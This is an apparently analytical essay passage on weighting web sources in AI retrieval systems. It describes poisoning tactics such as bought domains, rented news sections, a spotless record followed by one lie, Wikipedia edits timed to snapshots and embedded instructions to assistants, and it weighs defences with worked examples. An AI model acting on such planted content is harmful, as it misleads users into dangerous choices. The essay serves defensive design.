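A publisher can claim on its own page that a doctor checked the article. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes planted documents that include such signs of authority. A system can ignore these claims unless it can confirm them elsewhere. Purchased reputations are harder to deal with because the links and ratings behind them are genuine.

Ratings usually belong to a name or a web address, and either can change hands. When the owner of an address stops paying for it, somebody else can register it, and the links from other sites still point there. CNET's sale was public, but it took outside journalists to expose what followed. A defunct local newspaper's address may pass to a supplement seller without anyone noticing. In the field test by Guerra and colleagues, pages on an established address appeared about twice as often as pages on submitted new sites.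 This gives only a rough idea of what an established address is worth, because the researchers did not test a lapsed one.

An attacker can also rent space on a site without buying the site. Suppose a newspaper sells a section of its website to the truck-route company, which publishes its page about Halvern Bridge there. In the earlier reranking example, the newspaper's prior of 0.75 would raise the page's score from 0.455 to 0.683, well above the council's 0.558, and the assistant would tell the driver "18 tonnes" again.

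Press releases work in a similar way. DFRLab describes a network of Chinese public relations firms whose sites carry paid releases alongside other material. The open model could reproduce, almost word for word, a release promoting a documentary by CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster. The release was probably right that the documentary existed, but anyone who paid the fee could have circulated something false.

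Patient attackers can build a reputation by publishing accurate information, then use it to spread a lie. Under the log-odds rule with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a site that has been right in all 200 checks has a weight of 5.3. If it then publishes one profitable lie, its weight falls only to 4.6. An honest new site that has been right in all 20 checks has a weight of 3.0, so the dishonest site would still prevail if the two disagreed.

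Counting only the latest 20 checks increases the penalty for the lie, because a record of 19 out of 20 gives a weight of 2.3. But an honest site that makes one mistake receives the same penalty, and no site can earn a weight above 3.0. Keeping separate records for each kind of claim would also help, because otherwise a site could build a good record by reporting football scores accurately, then use it to make false medical advice seem reliable.

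### archive.today

The website archive.today stores copies of web pages, and English Wikipedia linked to it nearly 700,000 times. Editors mostly used it to keep a source readable after the original page had disappeared. Readers often had to trust the copies because they had nothing left to compare them with.

*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that archive.today began attacking a small blog in January 2026, using its visitors' browsers to flood the blog with traffic. Wikipedia editors opened a request for comment on 7 February. Many hesitated to act because archive.today had the only surviving copy of some sources.

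On 18 February, editors found that archive.today's operator had altered some of the stored pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the blogger's name. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the alterations seemed intended to discredit the blogger. On 20 February, the discussion closed with a consensus to deprecate archive.today, remove links to it and eventually add it to the spam blacklist.

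One editor objected that a single unusual case didn't show the operator would tamper with pages in general. Others pointed to earlier misconduct. Editors had blacklisted the site in 2013, partly because an unauthorised bot was adding links to it, but reversed that decision in 2016.

The objection has some merit. The known alterations all came from one quarrel, so a stored page chosen at random was still very likely to be genuine. But the operator did not choose pages at random, so a copy is weak evidence on any subject the operator cares about, and outsiders can't list those subjects in advance. Money doesn't seem to have been the motive, so a builder who looked only for financial incentives would not have predicted the alterations.

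The case also complicates the use of archived pages to detect circular sourcing, because a system that uses them to find out which site published a claim first is trusting whoever runs the archive. The system could compare two unrelated archives or keep its own dated copies, though it would only have copies of pages it had already visited.

### Planting claims on a trusted host

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, yet a table of trust scores may give every page on it the same high weight. If an attacker adds a false sentence to an article, that sentence gets the same weight as the rest of the page until somebody removes it.

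Citations on Wikipedia can also make a bad source look respectable. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of them, Ukrainian Wikipedia 580 and English Wikipedia 133. DFRLab suspects coordination, partly because the same biographies cite the network in several languages. That is weak evidence, since editors often translate an article along with its citations. An editor looking for a source on a regional election may also cite the site without recognising it. A system that trusts whatever Wikipedia cites would trust the network whether or not the links were coordinated.

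A link can also signal disapproval. The same investigation found 153 explanatory notes on X that linked to Pravda sites, most of them to debunk a claim or to show where it had come from. A program that counted every link as an endorsement would have raised the network's score because of notes written to warn readers about it.

Editors often remove false edits to busy articles quickly, which protects people who read the live page more than systems that work from a stored copy. Suppose a developer copies Wikipedia once a month, and editors remove a false sentence after ten minutes. If the attacker adds the sentence at a random moment, the chance that the copy includes it is about 1 in 4,300. But an attacker who knows when the copying program will reach the article can add the sentence just beforehand, so that the copy almost certainly includes it. The sentence then stays in the system until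 the next copy.

Developers can copy Wikipedia at unpredictable times, or accept only text that has survived for several days. Neither precaution would have stopped the "Brazilian aardvark", which lasted for years, and the second would also delay corrections.

### What the defences cost honest sources

Most of these defences make it harder for honest publishers, as well as dishonest ones, to get a high weight. Suppose 1,000 new health sites appear in a year, 900 of them honest, and a system ignores every site for its first six months. The wait might discourage 95 of the 100 dishonest sites, but it would also exclude all 900 honest ones for half a year. Established publishers would lose nothing and face less competition during the wait.

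Defences aimed at a group of sources can also affect its honest members. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's sites and also filtered the Russian-language training data by topic. They had good reason to worry about one-sided war coverage, but a filter of that kind may also remove the work of independent Russian journalists who write about the same subjects and already have few places to publish.

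| Weighting rule | Cheapest attack | Countermeasure | Cost to honest small or new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question | A page worded to match it | A minimum source weight | The retired engineer's blog disappears, even if it is the only page about the cracks |
| Number of pages that agree | Copies on many cheap sites | Counting likely copies as one source | Local papers that share an agency report lose credit for any checking they did |
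| Trust score by type of source | A false label, or rented space on a news site | Outside proof of the type, and separate scores for paid sections | New organisations have a low score until someone classifies them |
| Age of the site and links to it | An old address bought from its owner | A fresh start after a change of owner or subject | An honest site that changes hands loses its standing |
| Track record | Many easy truths, then one valuable lie | Separate, recent records for each kind of claim | Small sites have too few checks to earn much weight, and one mistake hurts them more |
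| List of approved sites | A false claim planted on an approved site | Checks on the individual page and its author | Guest writers and minor contributors face more suspicion than staff |
| Wikipedia's text and citations | A false edit just before the system makes its copy | Only text and citations that have lasted several days | Corrections and newly cited sources reach users late |

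## Which rules a retrieval system should adopt

Every defence against gaming also harms honest sources in some way, so a builder has to decide which harms are worth accepting. People who disagree about this often start from one of four general policies.

### Four general policies

One policy is to judge each claim and ignore its source, since whether a bridge can carry 18 tonnes doesn't depend on who says so. A system that ignores names can't undervalue a speaker out of prejudice. It also has no rating panel that someone could capture, and nobody gains by buying an old web address for its reputation. The policy works well when a page contains its own evidence, as a mathematical proof does, because a capable model can check each step. Most facts that people look up don't come with evidence of this kind. For example, "7.5 tonnes" and "18 tonnes" are both plausible limits for a small bridge,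 and a model can't tell which is right from the claims alone.

With a fixed list of approved sources, experts can take their time choosing the sources, an attacker can't get a page retrieved by wording it cleverly, and somebody is clearly responsible when an answer is wrong. In *What makes a good search engine*, Coghlan, Spina and colleagues (2025) describe four imaginary search tools based on human roles. The closest to this policy is their "Teacher", which steers people to the best expert sources and debunks errors. They warn that such a tool limits people's choices and does harm if it is biased or wrong. A list suits a hospital's drug-information service, where staff can predict most questions. It does badly on questions its compilers didn't foresee, which is why fewer than half of the Icelandic service's answers from approved articles addressed the question.

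Learning the weights from data comes closest to measuring reliability. A program can cover thousands of sources that no panel has heard of and lower a source's weight as soon as it gets worse. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing used language models to describe pages and assess their quality, and that this cut low-authority content by 35% and duplicates by 76%. But cutting low-authority content does not necessarily reduce false content. A program that learns from agreement between sources will also learn the mistakes they share.

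The last policy lets users choose whose ratings apply. Someone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors could pick a library association's ratings, and a group that gained control of one set of ratings would mislead only the people who had chosen it. But people may choose raters who already agree with them. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people using a conversational search tool sought a narrower range of views than those using ordinary search, and an opinionated tool tended to reinforce what they already believed. Most users would probably never change the default, so whoever set it would still choose the ratings used for most answers.

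Coghlan and colleagues conclude that no single kind of search tool is best, and the same seems true of these policies. A builder can adopt narrower rules drawn from each.

### What developers and search companies have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wanted answers to questions such as whether the Earth is flat to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Where there are several points of view, the assistant was to describe the significant ones and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's rule of due weight, but the sentence doesn't settle whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when they differ. A popular belief about a diet, for example, might have almost no evidence behind it.

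In the same document, OpenAI writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all", but it is referring to instructions, not facts. OpenAI says a text has authority if the model should follow instructions in it, and web pages have none by default. An assistant can therefore believe the council's page about the weight limit while ignoring a line on it that tells assistants to recommend a particular haulier.

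OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in NewsGuard's question about why Zelensky had banned Truth Social. In October, the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

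The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on context, which covers earlier conversations, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and that it should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated material. Web search is a tool, so this would justify leaving out a weak page even when it matches the question best. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

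Mowshowitz's main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Telling a retrieval system to use "reliable sources" has a similar weakness, because it settles a choice between a health ministry and a spam site but not between two newspapers with decent records.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment about material it receives and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. In its guidelines, Google asks the people who rate its search results to consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, and to treat trust as the most important. Google uses these ratings to test changes to its search engine, and they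 do not directly set a page's position. Its preferred-sources feature applies the policy of user choice on a small scale by letting people pick outlets they want to see more often among top news stories. A publisher could learn from all this what the companies value, but not how much weight its own pages receive.

### Rate sources by subject and period

Separate ratings for each subject and period make sense if a source's error rate varies between subjects and over time, the system can tell which subject and date a claim belongs to, and the builder has checked enough claims to estimate each rate. CNET's history is evidence that error rates vary in this way. Sorting claims by subject can be hard. For example, Wikipedia's editors argued over whether a footballer's fashion line counts as sport. A system could give such borderline stories the lower of the two ratings.

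The shortage of checks is a more serious problem. If a builder has checked 200 of a newspaper's claims and divides them among ten subjects and four periods, each combination of subject and period has an average of five claims. Suppose the newspaper was right 90% of the time overall but in only two of the five recent medical claims checked. Five claims are too few to show that its medical reporting is right 40% of the time.

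The imaginary checks described for weighted voting help here too. If the overall record counts as ten imaginary checks, nine of them correct, and the builder has checked five medical claims and found two correct, the estimate for medicine is (9 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 73%. If the builder had instead checked 50 medical claims and found 20 correct, the estimate would be (9 + 20) / (10 + 50), or 48%. The overall record matters less as specific evidence accumulates. With this adjustment the rule has little downside, and builders should adopt it.

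### Let evidence about the claim overturn the rating

A rating summarises a source's past claims, but even careful publishers make mistakes. Some are visible, such as a 75-tonne limit on a small road bridge. Bayes' rule also requires stronger testimony for less likely claims. OpenAI's October revision contains a similar idea about actions. In its example, which KIberblick describes, an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first when a bill's bank details have changed.

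Critics can reply that this rule relies on the model's judgment, which may be worse than the rating. Models have accepted impossible statistics from a confidently worded source, and they judge how surprising a claim is by training data that may be years old. Suppose a model puts the odds that Halvern Bridge has a new limit at 1 to 99, because every page in its training data gave the old limit. If the council's order has a likelihood ratio of 95, the odds rise only to 95 to 99, so the system doubts the order even though it is correct.

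The error is in the starting odds. If councils change about one limit in 20 each year and the model's training ended two years ago, the odds of a change are roughly 1 to 9. The order raises those odds to about 10.6 to 1, or 91%. A system should therefore base its starting odds on how often such changes happen, not on whether the model has seen this one before. It should also require evidence from outside the page before giving a poor source more weight, because the page's author controls everything on it.

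### Count independent origins

A copy that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true adds no evidence, but a system has to recognise copies before it can discount them. It will sometimes count two reporters as one source because both quoted the same sentence from the council, even though each also phoned the engineer to check the claim. Newspapers have less reason to check stories if doing so earns them no extra credit.

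A site that only sometimes copies deserves partial credit. When a system can't tell how much a site copies, it should lean towards treating similar pages as one source. An honest reporter loses some credit this way, but counting copies as separate sources would let anyone strengthen a false claim by republishing it.

Aral and colleagues propose a related rule, that AI search companies adopt diversity quotas for reliable sources. They found that AI search linked to the thousand most visited websites more often than ordinary search did, and to less visited ones less often. A quota might help small publishers, but five websites that reprint one press release could satisfy it unless it counted the origins of the information instead of the websites.

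### Attribute a claim when reliable sources conflict

If an assistant chooses one side of a real disagreement and states it as fact, the reader can't tell that it made a choice. Aral and colleagues want companies to mark contested claims with a visible badge. In experiments they cite, people who used a language model for search finished in half the time. Their accuracy was similar when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting how confident the system was reduced this overreliance without slowing people down.

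Anyone who persuades a single respectable outlet to dissent could turn a settled fact into a controversy. Suppose three reliable newspapers have each inspected the bridge and report cracks, while a fourth reports none. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the prior odds are even, the odds of cracks are 9 × 9 × 9 / 9, or 81 to 1, so writing "newspapers disagree about whether the bridge is cracked" would be false balance. If only two newspapers had inspected it and they disagreed, the odds would be even, and the system should attribute both reports.

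So the rule should depend on how much doubt remains, not merely on whether a source dissents. A builder might require attribution whenever the less likely answer has a probability above 10%, or above a lower threshold where mistakes are dangerous. The system should first check whether the sources really disagree, since different dates or definitions can explain different figures, as they did for the warehouse fire.

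### Publish ratings, with reasons and a way to appeal

Publishing a source's rating lets people who know the source well spot mistakes in the rating. It also makes favouring an advertiser riskier for a company. And a newspaper that loses readers because of its rating has a fair claim to know why.

Aral and colleagues show how much companies can currently change without telling anyone. When they put identical queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the AI answers about Covid showed references, compared with 92% of other AI answers. Because the queries stayed the same, the change must have come from Google. Aral and colleagues link it to the new American administration, which is possible, but the data can't show Google's reasons.

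They propose that governments require large companies to publish audited "Answer Engine Transparency" reports. These would show how often AI answers appear, how citations are distributed among types of website, how many claims lack support and how many complaints the company receives about each topic. Every important claim would also link to the passage that supports it. For subjects such as public health, regulators could require a minimum number of visible links, with a fast appeal when a company systematically under-cites authoritative sources.

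These reports would show a broad shift from government websites to commercial ones. They probably wouldn't show a small increase in the truck-route site's trust score, even one large enough to put the site's false limit first. Only published ratings with a dated history of changes would show that increase.

European law may not fill the gap. According to Çetin and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act focuses on continually overseeing what users post on platforms, while its AI Act focuses on the safety of products before release. An assistant inside a search engine and a separate chatbot can therefore face different duties even though people use them for the same purpose. The report recommends overseeing both as sources of public information, wherever a company deploys them.

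Publishing ratings exposes the raters to pressure. A company that calls a newspaper unreliable may face lawsuits and angry politicians, and might respond by giving every powerful publisher a good rating. A rating would at least be easier to defend if the company cited specific claims it had checked rather than judging the newspaper's character in general. Appeals also take time, but that is a more manageable problem. If 5% of 10,000 rated publishers appealed each year and each appeal took ten hours, the company would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. A large company can afford that, but a small firm with its own retriever can't, and could instead publish its list and accept corrections by email.

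### Raise weights slowly and lower them fast

An adversary can behave well for a while to profit from one lie, so good conduct is weaker evidence than bad conduct. A trusted source that has been sold is also most dangerous immediately after the sale, before anyone notices. Both are reasons for a retrieval system to raise its trust in a source slowly and lower it quickly.

The rule can easily punish honest sources for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a builder checks 20 of a site's claims each month. If a single mistake triggers the penalty, a site that is right 95% of the time will be penalized in 64% of months. If the penalty requires three mistakes, that site will be penalized in only 7.5% of months, while a site that has declined until half its claims are false will still be penalized almost every month.

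This threshold doesn't catch a site that tells one carefully chosen lie. Builders therefore need a separate penalty for fabrication, such as an invented quotation, because a single proven case is good reason to distrust the rest of the site. The penalty should require proof, or competitors will use false accusations to remove one another.

Letting new sites gain trust only slowly protects established publishers from competition, which is a serious drawback. A builder can reduce it by checking a new site's claims sooner instead of waiting for the site to age, because twenty checks in the first week give better evidence of its reliability than six months without any.

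### Decline to answer when only weak sources exist

Declining to answer makes sense if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Citations make this more likely, because even incorrect citations increase readers' trust. Aral and colleagues report that this increase was larger among people with less education and people who didn't work in technology.

A retrieval system should give an answer only if the odds that it is right exceed the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, which is the same threshold as for printing a claim. A single report from an unknown website, which raised belief to 70% in the earlier example, gives odds of about 2.3 to 1. Those odds are high enough for a café's opening hours, where a mistake wastes a short walk, but too low for sending an 18-tonne lorry over a cracked bridge.

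But silence can also do harm, because someone who gets no answer may ask a worse source or guess. Obscure subjects often have only weak sources, and a strict rule would hide them, including the retired engineer's blog. A better rule is for the assistant to report what it found without endorsing it: "I found one personal blog that reports cracks, and nothing to confirm it. Please check with the council." That answer gives the driver a reason to be careful.

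### Where the rules conflict

Openness makes a retrieval system easier to game, because careless sites can copy any signal that a company says it rewards, such as a named medical reviewer. Track records are safer to publish. If the company checks randomly chosen claims and keeps the next sample secret, a site's easiest way to earn a good record is to be right. The company can then publish past checks, scores and reasons, and withhold only its upcoming samples and some details of how it detects copies and spam.

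Fast penalties conflict with the right to appeal, because a site loses weight before it can contest the decision. A provisional penalty with a fixed deadline for review would limit the damage. Raising trust slowly can also conflict with rating sites by subject. When a respected newspaper opens a science desk, starting the desk with no record ignores useful evidence about the newspaper's editors, but giving it the newspaper's full trust lets the owner sell that trust. Counting the newspaper's record as a few imaginary checks of the new desk is a reasonable compromise, provided the builder cancels them when the owner changes.

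### One medical question and five pages

Suppose a patient asks whether Corlatine, a hay-fever tablet, is safe to take with ibuprofen. Corlatine, its record and the five pages below are fictional. Before the search, the system's builder found that 90% of the drug combinations people ask about are safe, so the prior odds of safety are 9 to 1. Each ratio comes from the source's record on drug interactions.

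| Page | Answer | Likelihood ratio for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator's notice, 2026 | Unsafe | 45 |
| Manufacturer's press release about its trial, 2021 | Safe | 3 |
| Health news site, 2021 | Safe | 6 |
| Pharmacy chain's advice page, 2022 | Safe | 10 |
| New blog signed by a hospital pharmacist, 2026 | Unsafe | 1, because it has no record |

Suppose also that a false "yes" does 20 times as much harm as a true "yes" does good. The assistant should then say "yes" only if the odds of safety exceed 20 to 1.

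If the system treats every page as independent, the odds of safety are 9 × 3 × 6 × 10 / 45, or 36 to 1, and it tells the patient that the combination is safe. But the news site and the pharmacy took their statements from the press release without checking them. If the system counts the three pages as one origin, the odds are 9 × 3 / 45, or 0.6 to 1, and the probability of safety falls from 97% to 38%.

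A good answer would be: "Avoid taking them together until you have asked a pharmacist. The medicines regulator warned against the combination in 2026. The manufacturer reported no problem in a 2021 trial, and the other pages that call the combination safe rely on that report." The assistant can give this advice without being certain that the drugs interact, because calling a pharmacist takes little effort.

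The four general policies would give different answers. If the system ignored sources and found no evidence in the wording, it could only count pages, and "safe" would win by three to two. An approved list containing only the regulator would produce "unsafe". Weights learned from agreement might favour the three pages that repeat one another. A patient who had chosen to trust the pharmacy chain would read "safe".

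Changing one detail at a time shows how much each specific rule matters. In every row below, the press release and its copies count as one origin.

| Change | Odds of safety | Probability | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 to 1 | 38% | Warn the patient and attribute both views |
| One rating for the regulator's whole website, with a ratio of 9 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Report an unresolved conflict |
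| The 2021 trial tested an older, weaker tablet, so its ratio is 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 17% | Warn the patient more firmly |
| The notice turns out to concern only the injected form | 27 to 1 | 96% | Say "yes" for the tablets |
| The search fails to find the notice | 27 to 1 | 96% | Depends on the rule |

Rating sources by subject is important because the regulator is much more reliable on drug interactions than on the other topics its website covers. The case of the injected form shows why a high rating should be only a starting point. A system that relied on the regulator's headline would give a wrong answer that it could have avoided by reading the notice.

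In the last row, the rule about odds and the rule about weak sources disagree. The odds exceed 20 to 1, so the assistant could say "yes". But most of that confidence comes from the general safety of drug combinations, and the only evidence about this one is a manufacturer's press release. The blog is new, so it has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If the builder had trusted the pharmacist's signature and given the blog a ratio of 5, the odds would have fallen to 5.4 to 1 and the patient would have received a warning. This is a real drawback of the slow-gain rule, but the rule isn't clearly wrong, because a rival manufacturer could have written the same blog.

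The system can settle the matter by searching the regulator's site for Corlatine. If it finds the notice, it passes the warning on to the patient. Suppose it finds nothing, and the regulator publishes notices for 80% of dangerous combinations and for no safe ones. Finding nothing is then five times as likely if the combination is safe as if it is dangerous. The odds that it is safe rise to 135 to 1, and the assistant can say "yes" and cite both the trial and the search.
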